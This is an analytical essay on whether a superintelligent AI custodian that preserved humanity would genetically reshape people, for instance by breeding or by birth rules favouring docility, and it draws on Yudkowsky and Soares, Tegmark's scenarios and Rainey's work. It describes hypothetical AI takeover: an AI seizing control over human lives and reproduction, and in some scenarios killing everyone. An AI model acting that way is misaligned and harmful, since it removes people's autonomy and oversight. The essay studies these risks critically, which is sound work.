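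Culture can also push a trait in the opposite direction from selection. Selection strongly favours women who have children early, but women in Europe and the United States were having their first child much later by the end of the twentieth century (*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, 2025). Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016) discuss this kind of conflict in *When genes and environment disagree*, their commentary on Beauchamp. In Scotland, observers in the first half of the twentieth century expected intelligence to fall because people with low test scores had larger families, but scores rose between the surveys of 1932 and 1947.

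Douglas Ewbank, who did the statistical work on the Framingham study, told TIME that a new school-lunch programme could wipe out the changes he and his colleagues had predicted over ten generations. The genetic change would remain, he added, and the women would be 2 cm shorter than they would have been without it.

In a closed human population, the first large changes would probably be cultural. Immigrant families often lose their grandparents' language by the third generation, and a community that no longer farmed or governed itself could lose those skills as quickly. Unlike a lost gene variant, a lost skill can come back if someone has written it down or another community still practises it.

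## Would a humanity preserved by a more powerful custodian be reshaped?

Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined people as a captive population, like the animals in hatcheries, zoos and laboratories, under a custodian that controls their living conditions and survival. The custodian is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Nobody has observed how such a custodian would treat people, and the literature is thin. It consists mostly of essays, forum posts, a public lecture and a few theoretical papers. Most of the writers offer domestication as a comparison without working out how fast people would be domesticated or what that would require.

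### The argument

The case that a custodian would reshape humanity has four premises:

1. The custodian keeps human beings alive, and they go on reproducing biologically for many generations.
2. Some people have more children than others.
3. The difference goes with heritable traits, in roughly the same direction each time.
4. The custodian does not cancel the effect.

If all four hold, people's inherited traits shift towards those of the people who have the most children under the custodian's conditions. The breeder's equation describes this shift, and biologists would hardly dispute it. In an essay for Worldcrunch, Robert Brooks, an evolutionary biologist who has written about AI and human evolution, calls natural selection an inevitable consequence of genetic differences in reproduction. But the argument leaves open which traits would change, how far, and whether anyone should mind.

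The third premise requires selection to act in roughly the same direction over time. In modern societies, selection on education may weaken or reverse when wages or childcare prices change. A custodian that kept people's circumstances the same for centuries would remove much of that variation. Weak selection can add up if it is steady, so a change of 0.02 standard deviations per generation comes to 0.5 after 25 generations, while a change of 0.05 that reverses every generation comes to almost nothing.

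### Would people still be having children?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise that humanity would be preserved. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. An entry in the book's online supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, considers horses as a counterexample. The horse population has fallen by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were still useful, and people kept others because they loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could rearrange the same matter and energy into something more useful. Human survival would then depend on whether it cared about people. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, it would have to enjoy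 having people around more than it enjoyed anything it could build from them.

*The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, a Mercatus Center commentary, takes the opposite view, that dependency and domestication are far more likely than extinction. It argues that differences in intelligence usually lead to submission or parasitism rather than annihilation, as when people turned wolves into dogs. This reading of the record is selective, because people also exterminated wolves across much of Europe and North America and have driven many other species extinct.

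Yudkowsky and Soares allow for some kinds of preservation, but most involve no births and so no genetic evolution. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they mention brains in amber, a digital record of how people's atoms used to be arranged, and occasional simulations of humans in a controlled setting.

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes scenarios that fit the premise better, and Conn (2017) summarises twelve of them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI enforces strict rules that most people approve of. In "Protector God", an AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's sense of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Conn's one-sentence summaries do not mention heredity, but people in all three scenarios could go on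 having children, and in the last they could evolve under a custodian without knowing they had one.

Long lives would slow any such change. If people under care lived for a thousand years and had children at an average age of 300, then 700 years would contain about two generations instead of 25. If nobody died and the custodian kept the population size constant, there would be no births and gene frequencies would not change.

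Selection could act much faster on digital people than on biological ones. A copy would be almost identical to its original, so heritability would be close to 1. Suppose one digital person in a hundred works without complaint, and in each round of copying the custodian makes twice as many copies of each such person as of anyone else. After ten rounds, which might take an afternoon, these people would make up about 91 per cent of the population.

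### Breeding on purpose

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct case that an AI might breed people. In its scenario, a superintelligence selects humans for obedience, calm, specialised abilities or bodies that need fewer resources. The process might begin with encouragement for certain couples, and with genetic changes that the AI presents as disease prevention. Later the AI could speed this up with gene editing, eggs and sperm grown from other cells, and artificial wombs. Editing would make most of the population genetics irrelevant, because a custodian could change a trait in a single generation regardless of who had the most children.

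The weak point in the comparison with dog breeding is the motive. People bred dogs to hunt, guard and herd because dogs did these jobs better than anything else available. A superintelligence that had no use for human labour would not need to breed better workers, and one that already controlled everything would gain little from making people more obedient.

A custodian's taste is a more plausible motive for reshaping humans than their usefulness to it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a preference for preserving humans would probably want to edit them somewhat. They compare this to conservation-minded people, who mean well but might still edit child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites out of nature if they could. They also describe an AI that lets humanity grow and change but steers the change towards its own odd preferences.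 They offer these as examples of how partial caring could go wrong, and say explicitly that they are not predictions.

A custodian might also do much of its selecting at the start, when it decides whom to preserve. Suppose it kept only the most cooperative 1 per cent of people, and cooperativeness had a heritability of 0.3. The founders would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the old mean, and their children about 0.8 above it, even without a breeding programme. Even if the custodian accepted everyone, people who refused its protection would leave no descendants in its care.

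### Breeding by accident

A custodian with no interest in people's temperament would still need rules about homes, partners and births, and any such rule could favour some people over others. The 70-day limit on pairs of white-footed mice was set only for scheduling, but it favoured some mice over others. For people, the equivalent might be a long application for a family home, which patient and trusting couples would complete more often than suspicious ones.

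Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, considers an extreme version in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People would still reproduce and pass on genes, but their fitness would depend on staying attached to the system. Those who got on badly with it would tend to have fewer children. The AI would not need to reproduce or have any aim concerning human heredity.

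This may already be starting in a small way. According to the institute's own account, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and his colleague Michael Hochberg point out that AI systems influence partner choice, careers and access to education. Selection could act through these influences, but a dating app that changes who meets whom has no evolutionary effect unless it also changes how many children people with different genes have, or which genes end up together.

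An article on the Human Progress website about people domesticating AI defines biological domestication by control over reproduction. By that definition, a custodian that issued birth permits would be domesticating people, whatever it thought of their characters.

Limits on family size would weaken this kind of selection without removing it. Suppose the custodian allows at most three children, and a fifth of people have none, two-fifths have two and two-fifths have three. The average is two, so the population stays the same size. Crow's index is then 0.3, and a trait's selection differential can be at most 0.55 standard deviations. If the correlation between docility and number of children is 0.1, the differential is 0.055 standard deviations.

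The table compares this case with two deliberate programmes. One copies the selection in the Russian fox experiment, and the other only prevents the least docile tenth of people from having children, while everyone else has the same number. The heritability of docility is assumed to be 0.3, somewhat below the usual estimates from twin studies of personality. All changes are in standard deviations.

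| Who has the children | Selection differential | Change per generation | After 8 generations (220 years) | After 25 (700 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most docile fifth of women and twentieth of men | 1.73 | 0.52 | 4.2 | Too far to extrapolate |
| Everyone except the least docile tenth | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone, under rules that slightly favour docile people | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

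Even the seemingly mild rule of excluding the least docile tenth would, after 700 years, make the average person as docile as someone at today's 93rd percentile. No generation would notice much, since the change from parents to children would be only about twice as fast as the fall in the Icelandic education score. The accidental rules would bring the average to about today's 66th percentile. These figures assume heritable variation does not run low and the custodian's conditions never change, so they are closer to upper estimates for each set of rules than to forecasts.

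In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) is mainly interested in whether a person and an AI could become parts of one unit that reproduces and evolves as a whole, as two microbes did in forming the complex cell. This would require children to inherit the interactions with AI that affect fitness, and copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's would be enough. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, raise the same possibility and call it speculative. The AI in this scenario is a partner rather than a keeper, but the two cases could overlap if a custodian assigned the devices.

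### Complete care

Relaxed selection would not depend on the second and third premises, because harmful mutations would build up even if every couple had exactly two children. A custodian that gave everyone equally good food, protection and medical care would remove most of the selection against those mutations. By Lynch's main estimate, people would lose about a fifth of their fitness in 25 generations, measured as if the care were absent, but they might never notice the loss while the care continued.

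It might not go this far, because some selection would continue before birth, whatever care people received afterwards. A custodian with advanced medicine could also find and repair new mutations in embryos, which no zoo can do. The greatest risk therefore comes from intermediate care, which is good enough to keep nearly everyone alive and fertile but not good enough to repair the mutations that accumulate.

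### Could the custodian hold humanity steady?

The strongest objection to the argument concerns the fourth premise. Zoos fail to stop adaptation because they have few animals, little money and no way of identifying most of the genes involved. A superintelligence could read every newborn's genome and compare it with the founders'. It could also freeze embryos from the first generation and use them for a tenth of all later births. Under the rule that excludes the least docile tenth, using these embryos would by itself limit the total shift to about 0.6 standard deviations, however long the rule lasted.

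If the custodian is that capable, unnoticed selection is implausible. It would know what its housing rules were doing to people's descendants, and any lasting change would be one it wanted or did not care enough to prevent. The argument would then depend on the custodian's aims, and evidence from hatcheries and zoos has no bearing on those. That evidence is more relevant to a less capable or less attentive custodian, such as a government, a company, or an AI told to keep people safe but given no instructions about their genes. The delta smelt hatchery, for instance, kept careful pedigrees and added wild fish, and its stock still seems to have adapted to captivity.

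Holding gene frequencies steady would not be neutral either. Human populations were changing before any custodian took charge, so the custodian would have to pick a date and treat the people of that date as the standard. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar worry about an AI that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s however much people outgrow them. A custodian that decides which frozen embryos parents may use also controls reproduction at least as closely as one that breeds for docility.

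The preserved people might instead control their own reproduction. That would rule out deliberate breeding, unless they chose it themselves, and make accidental selection by housing rules less likely. Evolution would still continue, as the Icelandic and American figures show. To prevent it, people would have to agree to limit one another's choices, and many would reasonably prefer the slow genetic change.

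### Training before breeding

A custodian that wanted docile people could get them sooner by raising them to be docile than by breeding them. One reader made this point in a comment on *Are we the Wolves now?*, giving conditioning as an example of how an AI could shape people psychologically.

Brooks reached a similar conclusion about AI in general. In his 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, he considers many ways AI could alter people's surroundings and so affect selection. According to SciTechDaily, he concludes that the effects on gene frequencies are likely to be small compared with the immediate effects on people's lives and culture. He also warns that evolution is hard to predict even in organisms under controlled conditions. Brooks had in mind a world with many kinds of AI, where people still run their own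 lives, so his conclusion applies only partly to a custodian with full control over births.

Genetic change would matter more if custody lasted many generations, or if it ended, because a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in temperament would remain after people had relearned any lost skills.

### What would count as a loss?

If the preserved people were never released, conservationists' objection to adaptation to captivity would not apply to them, and the change might not be a loss.

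Captive-bred animals can be judged by how well they do when released into the wild, but it is hard to say what the wild would be for humans. Human ancestors lived as foragers for most of their history, but few people would call a trait a defect just because it would have hurt a forager. Many adults can digest milk because of gene variants that spread after people began keeping dairy animals, and this is not generally considered damage. Inherited change alone is therefore not a loss, and deciding whether a preserved humanity had been harmed would require a different test.

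Independence is the closest human equivalent to a captive animal's ability to survive in the wild. A preserved population would have lost it if people could no longer feed themselves, bear children safely or resist disease without the custodian. People already depend on farms and hospitals, but they run and repair these themselves. Under a custodian, the knowledge and machinery would belong to someone else. A population could test for this loss by having volunteers live without the custodian's help for a while.

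The power to leave, or to refuse, is harder to test, because selection could act on the wish to use it. Suppose 60 per cent of the first generation approve of the custodian, and approval depends on the same temperament that the rule against the least docile tenth selects for. After 25 generations about 96 per cent would approve, even though the care had not improved. The lament of the people in Tegmark's zoo could disappear in the same way. *Are we the Wolves now?* ends its discussion of ethics by asking whether people could still question their situation or would have been bred to accept it. An outsider could learn very little from the later generations' approval about whether the custodian deserved it.

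But people might still have good lives even if selection had made them approve of those lives. Jones (2026) begins the Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI’s Pet?* by contrasting his two dogs, which are well fed, healthy and playful and do no work, with wolves that hunted and took risks. According to the forum post, dogs are also generally happier than captive wolves. That comparison is unfair because wolves did not evolve to live in captivity. It would be fairer to compare dogs with free wolves, but nobody knows how to do that with any confidence.

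Another argument on this side comes from what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Different rules about partners and births lead to different children, so the docile descendants would not exist under other rules. If their lives are worth living, the custodian has not made any of them worse off. This seems to me a good reply to the claim that the custodian wrongs each descendant by selecting for docility, but it does not answer someone who thinks the human future is worse if it contains only people who cannot say no.

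Hochberg called a merger of humans and AI "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many great transitions in the history of life involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms. But Rainey writes in a 2026 paper that humans could end up in a position similar to that of the mitochondrion, even though they made the AI. The mitochondrion descends from one of the microbes that formed the complex cell. It supplies the cell's energy, but it has lost most of its genes and come under the control of the nucleus. A merger with AI could be stable and still be bad for people because they, presumably unlike mitochondria, have interests of their own.

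Yudkowsky and Soares use another measure of the loss. They would regard it as a tragedy for humanity to live happily in a terrarium when it could have spread among the stars. By that standard, the loss would be complete on the first day of custody, before any gene frequencies had changed, and would be just as great if the custodian kept people exactly as they are.

*Are we the Wolves now?* closes by asking whether a few wolf packs would survive in the wild. A human population outside the custodian's control would show how far the people under care had changed, keep gene variants they had lost, and give anyone who wanted to leave somewhere to go.
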